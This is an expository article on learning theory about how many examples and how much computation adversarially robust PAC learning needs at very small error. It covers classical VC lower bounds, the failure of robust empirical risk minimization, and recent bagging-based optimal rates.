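# Adversarially robust learning at very small error: how many examples and how much computation it takes

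## Error, confidence and two standards of efficiency

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose input somebody may tamper with. In the standard example, someone alters a photograph of a school bus very slightly, and the classifier labels it an ostrich. Tampering at test time, after training, is called an evasion attack, as opposed to a poisoning attack, in which the adversary corrupts the training data.

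Learning theory studies how many examples and how much computing time it takes to train a classifier that withstands such attacks. The problem changes when the tolerated error rate, ε, is as small as one in a million or one in a trillion. In the classical theory, the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε, so each further digit of accuracy requires ten times as many. Whether fewer examples can suffice depends on where the factor 1/ε comes from, which ordinary learning theory explains without involving an adversary.

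### Learning from random examples

The usual framework is PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown probability distribution D produces inputs x, and a target function c gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner receives m independent labelled examples and outputs a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) on a fresh input from D. This error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probability δ allows for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative.

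The learner also knows a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate functions. In the realizable case, some member of H is always right. The guarantee has to hold for every target in H and every distribution D, and the sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner achieves it. In the agnostic case, where no member of H need be always right, the learner only has to come within ε of the best hypothesis in H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) summarizes the difference: sample complexity grows with 1/ε² in the agnostic case and with 1/ε in the realizable case. The realizable case is therefore easier, and any obstacle to learning there is also an obstacle in the agnostic case.

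*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* gives the example of learning what counts as a medium build in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner does not know these limits. It sees m randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and draws the tightest rectangle around those of medium build. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so mistakes can occur only in the margin between the two. Suppose a strip of probability ε/4 runs along the inside of each side of the true rectangle. If every strip contains at least one example, the margin has probability less than ε. A given strip stays empty with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, so some strip stays empty with probability at most 4(1 − ε/4)^m, and (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples push this below δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 1,750 men. The number of examples in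 this formula grows in proportion to 1/ε but only logarithmically in 1/δ.

For classes without such a convenient shape, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label the set in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, thresholds on a line are the functions that output 1 for x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. A threshold can give a single point either label, depending on t, but for two points x₁ < x₂, no threshold outputs 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. So d = 1, although the class is infinite. Intervals on a line have d = 2, axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have d = 4, and half-spaces in n dimensions have d = n + 1. A finite class H has d at most log₂|H|.

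Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in this distribution-free sense exactly when d is finite. They also showed that any learner that outputs a hypothesis in H consistent with its sample succeeds with

max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) )

examples. The factor log(1/ε) next to d bothered theorists for decades, since the known lower bounds lacked it. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, got rid of it with a majority vote among classifiers that the learner trains on overlapping parts of the data. Roughly, if one classifier has a sizeable error region, then plenty of the examples held back from it fall in that region, and another classifier that fits those examples will seldom be wrong in the same place. The vote need not belong to H, so the learner is improper. With Hanneke's result, the sample complexity of realizable PAC learning is

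Θ( (d + log(1/δ)) / ε ),

where Θ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

### Where the factor 1/ε comes from

The lower bound is much easier to prove than the upper bound, which requires designing an algorithm. Suppose H contains two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, that agree on some inputs and differ on others, and that the distribution puts probability 2ε on a region R where they differ and the rest where they agree. Until a training example lands in R, the data look the same whichever of the two is the target, so no amount of computation can tell them apart. Each draw misses R with probability 1 − 2ε, so m draws all miss it with probability (1 − 2ε)^m.

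When that happens, the learner still has to output a classifier. At every point of R the classifier agrees with one of h₁ and h₂ and disagrees with the other, so its errors against h₁ and h₂ add up to at least 2ε, and one of them is at least ε. (If R has probability slightly more than 2ε, one of them exceeds ε.) For one of the two targets, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − 2ε)^m. Keeping this below δ takes about ln(1/(2δ))/(2ε) examples when ε is small. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.01, that is nearly two million examples to choose between two functions. Blumer and colleagues have a version with a better constant, ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). The one exception is a pair of functions that differ everywhere, where a single example is enough to tell them apart.

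This accounts for log(1/δ)/ε. The d/ε part comes from having to learn about many rare inputs instead of one rare region. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, starts from a set of d points that the class shatters. One point gets probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. A coin flip decides the label of each rare point. Because the class shatters the set, it contains a hypothesis that matches the labels, however the flips come out.

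Suppose the learner draws m = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average only (d − 1)/4 of the draws are rare points, and by a crude estimate there is at least an 8% chance that no more than half of the rare points appear. The learner can then only guess the labels of the missing points, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all the rare labels wrong, which gives an error of at least 2ε. Since its error can never exceed 8ε, an average of at least 2ε means that the error is above ε with probability greater than 1/7. The overall failure probability is therefore at least 8% × 1/7, or just above 1%, which is why the theorem requires δ ≤ 1/100. For d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 280,000 examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues made no serious attempt to improve the constant 32.

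*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves the same point by counting bits. The proof uses one common point with probability 1 − 4ε and d rare points that share the remaining 4ε equally. A classifier with error at most ε labels at least three quarters of the rare points correctly, so the training data must carry a number of bits proportional to d about their labels. An example carries at most one such bit if it is a rare point and none if it is the common point. Each example therefore provides at most 4ε bits on average, however the learner processes the data.

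### Two ways to count a robust mistake

The adversary may replace each input x with any input in a set U(x), where U is called the perturbation map. For images, U(x) is often the set of images in which no pixel differs from x by more than some small amount. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define the robust error of a classifier f as the probability, over a random labelled example (x, y), that U(x) contains some z with f(z) ≠ y. If every U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary error. A learner that must work for every perturbation map therefore needs at least as many examples as the classical lower bound requires, and Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a constant multiple of that number is enough.

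Realizability is also a stronger assumption here, because it requires some hypothesis in H to have zero robust error. This is impossible if the adversary can turn a typical positive input into a typical negative one.

This definition compares the classifier's answer at z with the label of the original x, which is reasonable if a permitted perturbation never changes the input's true label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) instead uses exact-in-the-ball robustness, which compares the answer at z with c(z), the target's label at z. A classifier h then fails on x if U(x) contains some z with h(z) ≠ c(z).

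The two definitions can give different results on the same input. Suppose the target is the threshold at 0, the adversary can shift an input by up to 0.1, and the input is x = 0.05, whose label is 1. If the learner has found the target exactly and the adversary shifts the input to −0.02, the classifier outputs 0. This is a mistake under the perturbation-map definition, since the original label was 1, but correct under the exact-in-the-ball definition, since the target also gives 0 at −0.02. A classifier that always outputs 1 makes no mistake on this input under the perturbation-map definition, but it fails under the exact-in-the-ball definition.

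Which definition fits depends on the task. Gourdeau's examples are pictures of boats and dogs, which lie far apart, and handwritten digits, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. Near such a boundary, scoring by the original label can give odd results. If the target is the AND of k input bits, inputs are uniformly random, and an adversary may flip one bit, then the target itself has robust error (k + 1)/2^k, while the constant function 0 has only 1/2^k. For k = 3 these errors are 1/2 and 1/8, so a learner that minimised robust error would choose the constant over the target. For parity functions, whose value changes with every flip of a relevant bit, the target has robust error 1.

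Exact-in-the-ball robustness avoids this, but counting a classifier's robust errors on a training set then requires the target's labels at points outside that set. The perturbation-map count needs only the training set. In a small example of Gourdeau's, one candidate target returns the first bit of the input, another returns the second, and the two bits always coincide under the data distribution. No sample, however large, distinguishes the candidates. Yet flipping one of the two bits makes them disagree, on every input, so any classifier has exact-in-the-ball error of at least ½ against one of them. Gourdeau extends the argument to every class except the trivial ones, which contain either a single function or two functions that differ on every input. With random examples and arbitrary distributions, then, no nontrivial class can be learned with exact-in-the-ball robustness to even a single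 flipped bit, so the question of how the difficulty depends on ε does not arise.

### The ordinary standard and the strict one

By the ordinary standard, a learner is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem (the VC dimension, say, or the number of input bits and the length of the target's description). Bshouty and Gavinsky state the PAC requirement in this form in *PAC = PAExact and other Equivalent Models in Learning*. The strict standard replaces 1/ε with log(1/ε). Since log₁₀(1/ε) is the number of digits of accuracy, the running time must be polynomial in the number of digits. Going from ε = 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the number of digits but multiplies 1/ε by a million.

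Both standards ask for log(1/δ), and it may look arbitrary to demand a logarithm for one parameter and not for the other. But the logarithm in δ comes almost for free. Suppose a learner reaches the desired error only half of the time. Run it twenty times on fresh data, and the probability that all twenty runs fail is below one in a million. It remains to pick out a good run, and fresh examples can do that too. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, uses the relevant calculation: a hypothesis with error above ε agrees with q fresh examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. So about ln(1/δ)/ε test examples expose a bad hypothesis with probability 1 − δ. (A practical test has to tolerate a few mistakes, since a good hypothesis may make some as well. This affects the constants only.)

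One can also skip the test and take a majority vote, which raises confidence but weakens the error guarantee. Bshouty and Gavinsky do this with nine runs. If each run fails with probability at most 1/8, the vote fails with probability at most 1/32, but the error bound rises from ε to 5ε. When at least five of the nine classifiers are good, the vote can be wrong only where at least one of those five is wrong, and their error regions together have probability at most 5ε.

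No comparable method works for ε. In the example of h₁ and h₂, a run whose sample missed R contains no information about R, so a vote among such runs only combines guesses. Validation doesn't help either, because test examples expose an error only when they land where the candidate is wrong, which happens at rate ε. Boosting, which trains later classifiers on the mistakes of earlier ones and then combines them, does lower the error. But once the error is down to ε, a learner that has only random examples needs about 1/ε draws to find each mistake. Bshouty and Gavinsky remark that Schapire's original boosting algorithm takes time polynomial in 1/ε, and so stops being efficient once ε is smaller than every inverse polynomial in the problem size.

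The strict standard is therefore unattainable in the classical setting. Reading an example takes at least one step of computation, so a learner that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) reads at most polynomially many examples in log(1/ε). By Ehrenfeucht and colleagues' lower bound, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, which is more than it can read once ε is small enough. The bound applies even to randomized learners, improper learners and learners with infinite computing power.

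For d = 10, leaving out constants and the δ term, the gap looks like this:

| ε | d/ε | d·log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1,000 | 66 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 199 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹³ | 399 |

At a million labelled examples per second, reading 10¹³ examples takes almost four months. Even 10⁷ examples are a lot if a person has to label each one.

The right-hand column shows the most favourable case, though, with the logarithm raised only to the first power. "Polynomial in log(1/ε)" also includes log₂⁶(1/ε), the power in one of Bshouty and Gavinsky's running times. At ε = 10⁻⁶ this is about 63 million, far more than 1/ε, and it drops below 1/ε only when ε is smaller than roughly 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The strict standard describes how resource use grows as ε shrinks, but it does not guarantee a saving at any particular ε.

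The lower bound assumes random examples and arbitrary distributions, so beating it requires dropping one of these assumptions. One option is to change the source of the data. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) show that a learner needs only d·polylog(1/ε) examples (d times a polynomial in log(1/ε)) when it receives random inputs on which its current classifier is wrong.

### When the distribution stays put

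The other assumption is weaker than it looks, because the distribution in both lower-bound arguments depends on ε: the region R has probability 2ε, and the rare points have total probability 8ε. Reducing ε tenfold therefore changes the distribution, making the rare points ten times rarer. In practice, the data source is usually fixed, and one collects more data from it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study this setting in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. They fix a distribution P and ask how fast the expected error falls as the number of examples n grows, with constants that may depend on P.

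Suppose H is finite, and let p be the smallest positive error of any hypothesis in H under the fixed P. The probability that some hypothesis with positive error is consistent with all n examples is at most |H|·(1 − p)^n. The expected error of any consistent learner therefore falls exponentially in n, so the number of examples needed to reach error ε grows only with log(1/ε), as the strict standard requires.

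Infinite classes can have worse rates. Bousquet and colleagues show that, leaving aside degenerate classes, exactly three cases occur: the optimal rate is exponential, e^(−n), or linear, 1/n, or the error goes to zero arbitrarily slowly. Thresholds on the real line are in the linear case, even though their VC dimension is 1. The class contains an infinite binary tree of questions (is the threshold above or below ½? If below, is it above or below ¼?) in which every finite sequence of answers is consistent with some threshold. This is called an infinite Littlestone tree, and a class can be learned at the exponential rate exactly when it has none.

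The possible rates also depend on the algorithm. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) study learners that output a hypothesis in H with the fewest training errors. They find four possible rates instead of three, and the additional one is log(n)/n.

An exponential rate gives limited assurance because its exponent depends on P, which the learner does not know. In the earlier example, two hypotheses differ on a region of probability p. If the learner guesses wrong there until it sees an example from the region, its expected error after n examples is p(1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01, about 2,300 examples bring this down to 10⁻¹². With p = 10⁻⁶, reaching the same error takes about 14 million, and the error hardly falls over the first few hundred thousand. A learner that has seen no example from the region cannot tell whether p is 0.01 and its expected error is already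 tiny, or p is 10⁻⁶ and its expected error has hardly fallen.

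## Robust learning from random examples: from exponential cost to the VC rate

Until August 2026, nobody had shown that robust learning can always match the ordinary rate of (d + log(1/δ))/ε random examples, and for some classes the best upper bound was exponential in the VC dimension d. Two recent proofs show that robust learning can always match the ordinary rate, although the most natural way of training a robust classifier can fail no matter how many examples it gets. All these results use the perturbation-map definition of robust error.

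### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

The natural learner is a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which picks the hypothesis in H that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. It is an idealized form of adversarial training, which searches for harmful perturbations of the training examples and fits the classifier to those too. Without an adversary, minimizing training errors is enough to learn every class of finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that RERM has no such guarantee, by constructing a class with d = 1 that no proper learner (one that must output a member of H) can learn robustly.

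A small version of their construction has 30 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every hypothesis labels all 30 inputs 1. For each choice of ten inputs, the class contains one hypothesis that is vulnerable at exactly those ten. It outputs 0 at a single point in each of their perturbation sets and 1 everywhere else. This gives 30,045,015 hypotheses, no two of which output 0 at the same point.

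This last property keeps the VC dimension at 1. Shattering two points would require one hypothesis that outputs 0 at both and another that outputs 0 at only one. Those two hypotheses would both output 0 at the same point, which the construction rules out.

Now let the data distribution be uniform on 20 of the 30 inputs, all with label 1. The hypothesis that is vulnerable only at the ten left-out inputs has zero robust error, so the problem is realizable. A learner that draws ten examples sees at most ten of the 20 inputs. It can choose a hypothesis that is safe at all the inputs it has seen, but that hypothesis must be vulnerable at ten of the others, and the data don't show which of the others belong to the distribution. If the ten examples are all different, 20 inputs remain unseen, and ten of them belong to the distribution. On average, five of the ten vulnerable inputs therefore belong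 to it, so the average robust error is 5/20, or 1/4. If some examples repeat, the average error is higher.

RERM does no better, since every hypothesis that is safe at the training examples has zero robust error on the training set, and RERM may return any of them. Ordinary risk minimization always achieves zero ordinary error here, because all 30 million hypotheses label the 30 inputs correctly.

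A proper learner would succeed with enough examples to see all 20 inputs. But on a version with 3m inputs, any proper learner that draws m examples has, for some distribution, robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combine the versions for all m into one class, in which each hypothesis outputs 0 on the inputs of every version but its own. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but for every sample size it contains a version too large for a proper learner to learn from that many examples.

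The usual justification for minimizing training errors does not extend to robust errors. It is that when d is finite and the sample is large enough, every hypothesis in H has a training error close to its true error. For robust errors, the relevant class instead contains, for each hypothesis, the set of examples on which that hypothesis is vulnerable. The VC dimension of this class can be arbitrarily large even when d = 1, and it is 10 in the 30-input example.

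The construction depends on large perturbation sets. Each of the 30 inputs needs about ten million points in its set, one for every hypothesis that is vulnerable there. If no U(x) has more than k points, the class of robust errors has VC dimension at most of order d·log k, by a bound of Attias and others quoted in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025). A single RERM then works with roughly d·log(k)/ε examples. That can still be a large number of examples. For a 32 × 32 pixel colour image in which each of the 3,072 colour values may shift by up to eight steps either way, log₂ k is about 12,500.

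Some classes avoid the factor. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) cites a result that, for half-spaces with perturbations of bounded size, the class of robust errors has VC dimension of order d. The 2019 paper left open whether any particular class of neural networks has a gap between proper and improper robust learning.

A majority vote solves the 30-input example. Since no two hypotheses output 0 at the same point, the vote of any three outputs 1 everywhere, which is correct. The constant function 1 is not in the class, so only an improper learner can output it.

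### Boosting and compression: the bound of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, some improper learner succeeds at robust learning. Their learner first runs RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is a fixed multiple of d, to produce a large but finite pool of classifiers. It then expands the training set to include all permitted perturbations of the training inputs, each with the label of the original input. The expanded set may be infinite, but two perturbations with the same label are interchangeable if each classifier in the pool makes the same prediction on both. The learner therefore keeps only one from each interchangeable group.

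The next step is boosting, which needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3 for any weighting of the perturbations. The pool always contains one. By ordinary PAC theory, there are n perturbations such that any hypothesis consistent with them has weighted error below 1/3. RERM, run on the training examples these n perturbations come from, classifies all perturbations of those examples correctly, including the n. Boosting therefore produces a list of classifiers such that, on each perturbation in the expanded set, at least 5/9 of them are correct.

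By random selection, the learner can shorten this list to O(d*) classifiers whose majority vote is still correct everywhere on the expanded set. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class obtained by swapping the roles of inputs and hypotheses.

So far this only shows that the vote makes no robust errors on the training set. The guarantee for future inputs comes from sample compression. The final vote depends on only k training examples, where k is of order d·d*, because each of the O(d*) classifiers comes from n examples. Fix which k of the m examples these are. The remaining m − k examples then act as an independent test, and a classifier with robust error above ε passes it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, so the probability that any choice gives a bad classifier that passes is at most m^k·(1 − ε)^(m−k).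 Setting this equal to δ leads to a sample complexity of

O( (d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε ).

For half-spaces d* is about as large as d, so the bound is roughly quadratic in d. For some classes d* reaches its maximum, 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10 that maximum is 2,047, and the product d·d* is 20,470, compared with 10 in ordinary learning. The bound depends on ε as in ordinary learning, apart from a logarithm. The 2019 paper ends with the question of whether the exponential factor could become linear, and suggests bagging and other ensemble methods as alternatives to RERM.

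### A conjecture about leave-one-out errors

One way to avoid the exponential factor is to ease the problem slightly. In robust learning with tolerance, the learner must withstand perturbations up to a radius r, but it is compared with the best hypothesis for a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)r. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM once with the larger radius and then smooth the result. The final classifier gives each input the label that the hypothesis gives to most points in a small ball around it. This removes isolated wrong points, like those in the 30-input example. The number of examples needed is linear in d, but it also grows with the number of input dimensions and with log(1/γ). Even with tolerance, a proper learner can fail on a class of VC dimension 1.

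In 2022, Montasser and colleagues found a new formulation of the original problem, based on leave-one-out errors. The learner trains on all but one of n examples and is tested on the one left out, and this is repeated for each example. If the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, the one left out is as good a test as a fresh example. A learner that makes at most L leave-one-out errors on every realizable set of n examples therefore has expected error at most L/n after training on n − 1.

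The formulation uses the global one-inclusion graph. Its vertices are all the data sets of n examples that some hypothesis in H classifies robustly. An edge joins two data sets if they differ in a single example, the differing examples have opposite labels, and the adversary can turn both of them into the same input z. A learner that has seen only the n − 1 shared examples and then receives z cannot tell which of the two data sets it is dealing with, so any label it outputs is wrong for one of them. The learner's answer gives the edge a direction, towards the data set for which the label is right. Every example with an edge pointing away from its data set is then a leave-one-out error.

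Finding a good learner therefore means finding good directions for the edges. The best directions give a learner that is close to optimal for every H and U. Given about twice as many examples as any other learner, it has at most four times that learner's error. But Montasser and colleagues could not determine how small its error is in terms of d. They conjectured that one can always direct the edges so that each data set has only O(d) examples with an outgoing edge. This would reduce the expected robust error to O(d/n), as in ordinary learning.

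### Why a vote succeeds where one RERM fails

The answer came from bagging (bootstrap aggregation), a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. It draws several new training sets at random from the original one, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, applies this to RERM. For each voter, the algorithm picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. In the realizable case, the vote has robust error

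O( (d + log(1/δ))/n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of voters depends on d*, but the number of examples does not.

To make the vote wrong, the adversary has to find a single perturbation that at least half of the hypotheses misclassify. In the 30-input example, the hypotheses are vulnerable to different perturbations, so no perturbation is misclassified by more than one of them. Montasser's proof shows that something similar holds for every class of finite VC dimension.

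Suppose a rule φ that does not depend on the training sample assigns to each input x one perturbation φ(x) in U(x). If every hypothesis is applied to φ(x) instead of x, the resulting class still has VC dimension at most d. RERM makes no mistakes at φ(x) for the training inputs, so by ordinary PAC theory its error at φ(x) on fresh inputs is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

This does not protect a single RERM, because the adversary chooses the perturbation after training. The choice depends on the training sample, so no fixed rule φ describes it. Against a vote over many RERMs trained on random samples, the most harmful perturbation of x is the one that the largest share of them misclassify. That perturbation depends on the data distribution and x, but not on any one sample, so a fixed rule can describe it.

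In symbols, let f_S be the RERM for a random sample S. The expected robust error of a single RERM is

E₍x,y₎ E_S sup_z 1[f_S(z) ≠ y],

where z ranges over U(x), and in the 2019 construction it stays above a constant. For the vote, the relevant quantity is

E₍x,y₎ sup_z E_S 1[f_S(z) ≠ y],

with the supremum and the average over samples in the opposite order. Montasser shows that it tends to zero as n grows. More precisely, the inputs for which some perturbation fools at least a fraction θ of the RERMs have total probability of order d/(θ²n) at most. A real learner has only one sample, and the bootstrap draws stand in for fresh ones.

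### At most 60d leave-one-out errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same realizable rate with a more elementary argument. Their variant, binomial bagging, forms each training subset by keeping each example with probability 1/2. The exact version takes a vote over the RERMs for all 2^m subsets of the m training examples. That is far too many to compute, but a random selection of subsets is enough in practice. The proof bounds the number of leave-one-out errors by counting subsets.

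Suppose some hypothesis in H robustly classifies all m training examples. For each example i, the RERMs for all subsets of the other examples vote. Example i is a leave-one-out error if the vote gives the wrong label at some perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ), called a witness. Let q be the number of leave-one-out errors, and choose one witness for each. The rest of the proof uses only these q witnesses, so the size of the perturbation sets doesn't matter.

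Half of all 2^m subsets omit example i. The majority vote of their RERMs is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of these RERMs are wrong there. Therefore at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets yield an RERM that is wrong at zᵢ. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so the average number of witnesses that an RERM gets wrong, taken over all subsets, is at least q/4.

Many subsets must then give classifiers with many errors. Let g be the fraction of subsets whose classifier is wrong at at least q/5 witnesses. No classifier is wrong at more than q witnesses, so the average number of errors is at most g·q + (1 − g)·q/5. For this bound to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

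Now describe each classifier by its error pattern, a string of q bits that shows at which witnesses it is wrong. There are 2^q possible strings, but a class of VC dimension d can produce only a few of them. According to Sauer's lemma, a standard result in combinatorics, the number is at most (eq/d)^d when q ≥ d, where e ≈ 2.718. For fixed d this grows only polynomially in q. At least 2^m/16 subsets have error patterns with q/5 errors or more, so at least one such pattern must come from

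2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But few subsets can share such a pattern. Some hypothesis has no robust errors on the training set, so RERM run on a subset returns a classifier with no robust errors on that subset. If the subset contains example i, this classifier is correct on all of U(xᵢ), including the witness zᵢ. A classifier that is wrong at zᵢ must therefore come from a subset that omits example i. All the subsets that share the pattern omit the same q/5 or more examples, so there are at most 2^(m − q/5) of them.

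Combining the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d. The left side is larger for every d ≥ 1, and it stays larger as q increases. Hence q is at most 60d.

For example, with d = 10 and a million training examples, there are at most 600 leave-one-out errors, so the expected robust error on a fresh input is at most 0.06%. When U(x) contains only x, the argument also gives a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary PAC learning.

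The 2022 conjecture also follows. If each edge of the graph points towards the data set whose label at z agrees with the bagged vote trained on the n − 1 shared examples, then every example with an outgoing edge is a leave-one-out error of the vote. Each data set has at most 60d such errors. Montasser proves a leave-one-out bound of the same order by the other method and notes that it settles the conjecture.

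### High probability and imperfect hypotheses

A bound on the expected error does not by itself give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Both papers get one with a technique by Aden-Ali and others, which Hanneke and Shaeiri apply as follows. They train a vote on the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1. Example t + 1, which that vote has not seen, serves as a test of it. Since the examples are exchangeable, the leave-one-out bound also bounds the errors on these tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust error of the votes is O((d + log(1/δ))/m). The learner outputs a majority vote among them. This final vote is wrong at a perturbation only if at least half of the individual votes are wrong there, so its robust error is at most twice the average.

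The agnostic case needs a different argument because RERM may misclassify examples from its own training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the same voters but drop the fixed majority rule. They compute the share of voters that output 1 at each input and average this share over votes on initial segments of the sample. Then they choose the cut-off for this average that makes the fewest robust errors on a held-out third of the data.

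The proof compares the examples that a random subset keeps with those that it omits. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the full sample does. On the omitted ones it may make more, but over m examples the expected excess is at most of order √(dm), because the errors of hypotheses from a class of VC dimension d can correlate only weakly with a random choice of subset. Disregarding a small amount α of loss on every example replaces √(dm) with d/α, which no longer grows with m. After choosing the best α, Hanneke and Shaeiri arrive at a robust error of at most

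R* + O( √(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ),

where R* is the smallest robust error of any hypothesis in H.

It follows that O((d + log(1/δ))/ε²) examples, the optimal agnostic rate, are enough to come within ε of R*. The full formula is more informative when errors are small. If R* is at most about ε, the number of examples is still proportional to 1/ε. But if R* is 1% and the learner must come within 10⁻⁶ of it, the number is of order 10¹¹ for d = 10, ignoring constants and the δ term.

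| | Realizable case | Agnostic case |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/ε, times a logarithm | d·d*/ε², times logarithms |
| Montasser, August 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², times a squared logarithm |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026 | d/ε | d/ε² |

The table omits the term for δ, which is log(1/δ)/ε in the realizable case and log(1/δ)/ε² in the agnostic case throughout.

Binomial bagging also leads to proper robust learners for classes with a finite projection number. This is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them disagree with it. The learner can output such a member instead of the vote, and O((k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε) examples suffice. In the 30-input example, the majority vote of all the hypotheses is 1 everywhere, and at most one in 30 million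 disagrees at any point. Every hypothesis in the class outputs 0 somewhere, so none matches the vote everywhere, and the projection number is at least 30 million. For the full 2019 class, it is infinite.

### The factor 1/ε remains

In the worst case over distributions and perturbation maps, realizable robust learning therefore takes Θ((d + log(1/δ))/ε) examples, the same as ordinary learning. For d = 10, d* = 2,047 and ε = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants, the 2019 bound is about 5 × 10¹¹ and the new one is 10⁷. The exponential factor in the 2019 bound came from d*, so removing it still leaves the 1/ε of ordinary learning. A robust learner with only random examples from an arbitrary distribution therefore cannot meet the strict standard either.

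The constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. For d = 10 and an expected robust error of 10⁻⁶, 600 million examples suffice by the 60d bound, whereas the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues for the same d and ε is about 280,000.

Both 2026 papers are preprints. The realizable rate has two independent proofs, and the leave-one-out count is short enough to check by hand. The optimal agnostic rate has only one proof, by Hanneke and Shaeiri. They leave open whether bagging would help in practice, where adversarial training often fits the training set well but generalizes poorly.

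For some perturbation maps, learning takes far fewer examples than in the worst case. Montasser and colleagues describe an adversary that can replace any input with any other, while H contains all functions on an infinite domain. The VC dimension is infinite, but only a constant function can be robust, and the learner can identify the right constant from a single example. In another of their examples, H consists of half-spaces in infinitely many dimensions and the adversary can corrupt all but s of the features, so the learner can ignore the corruptible features and learn a half-space in s dimensions.

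Such savings rarely affect the dependence on ε. In the same paper, Montasser and colleagues use their graph to define a dimension D for each pair of H and U, and prove that the sample complexity is at least of order D/ε and at most of order (D/ε)·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε. Except in trivial cases like the one with a single example, the perturbation map changes only the factor multiplying 1/ε.

To benefit from a favourable map, a learner may have to know U beyond the training examples. Bagged RERMs use only the perturbation sets of the training inputs. Suppose there are infinitely many pairs of inputs, each with one positive and one negative member, and a third input z for each pair. The adversary can turn exactly one member of each pair into z. The class contains every hypothesis that labels the pairs correctly, however it labels the third inputs. A learner that knows U needs no examples, since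 it can give each z the label of the input that can be turned into it. A learner that knows U only at the training inputs has to guess the label of z for every pair it has not seen. For any sample size, some choice of U keeps its expected robust error at 1/6 or more. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the guarantee for bagging does not cover it.

For a fixed distribution, the number of examples needed can grow by much more than a constant factor when learning must be robust. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others for data from two spherical Gaussian distributions in p dimensions, where ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples but robust learning takes at least on the order of √p/log p. This is consistent with the new bounds because half-spaces in p dimensions have VC dimension p + 1, so even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional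 to p in the worst case. Ordinary learning needs unusually few examples for this distribution, and robust learning loses part of that advantage.

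## What the vote costs: calls to a robust training procedure

The bagged vote matches ordinary learning in the number of examples, but it has to train many classifiers. One can measure this extra computation by treating RERM as a black box and counting the calls to it. In each call, the learner submits a labelled data set and gets back a hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on it. The count doesn't include how long each call takes, which depends on H and on the perturbation map.

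### Far fewer calls than in 2019

The 2019 learner runs RERM on every subset of a size proportional to d. With n training examples this takes O(n^d) calls, and boosting adds computation of order n^(d·d*). Montasser's bagging makes only O(d* + log(1/δ)) calls, and the rest of its work is of order d*·n. Its calls can also run in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must run in sequence because the earlier classifiers determine the weights of the examples.

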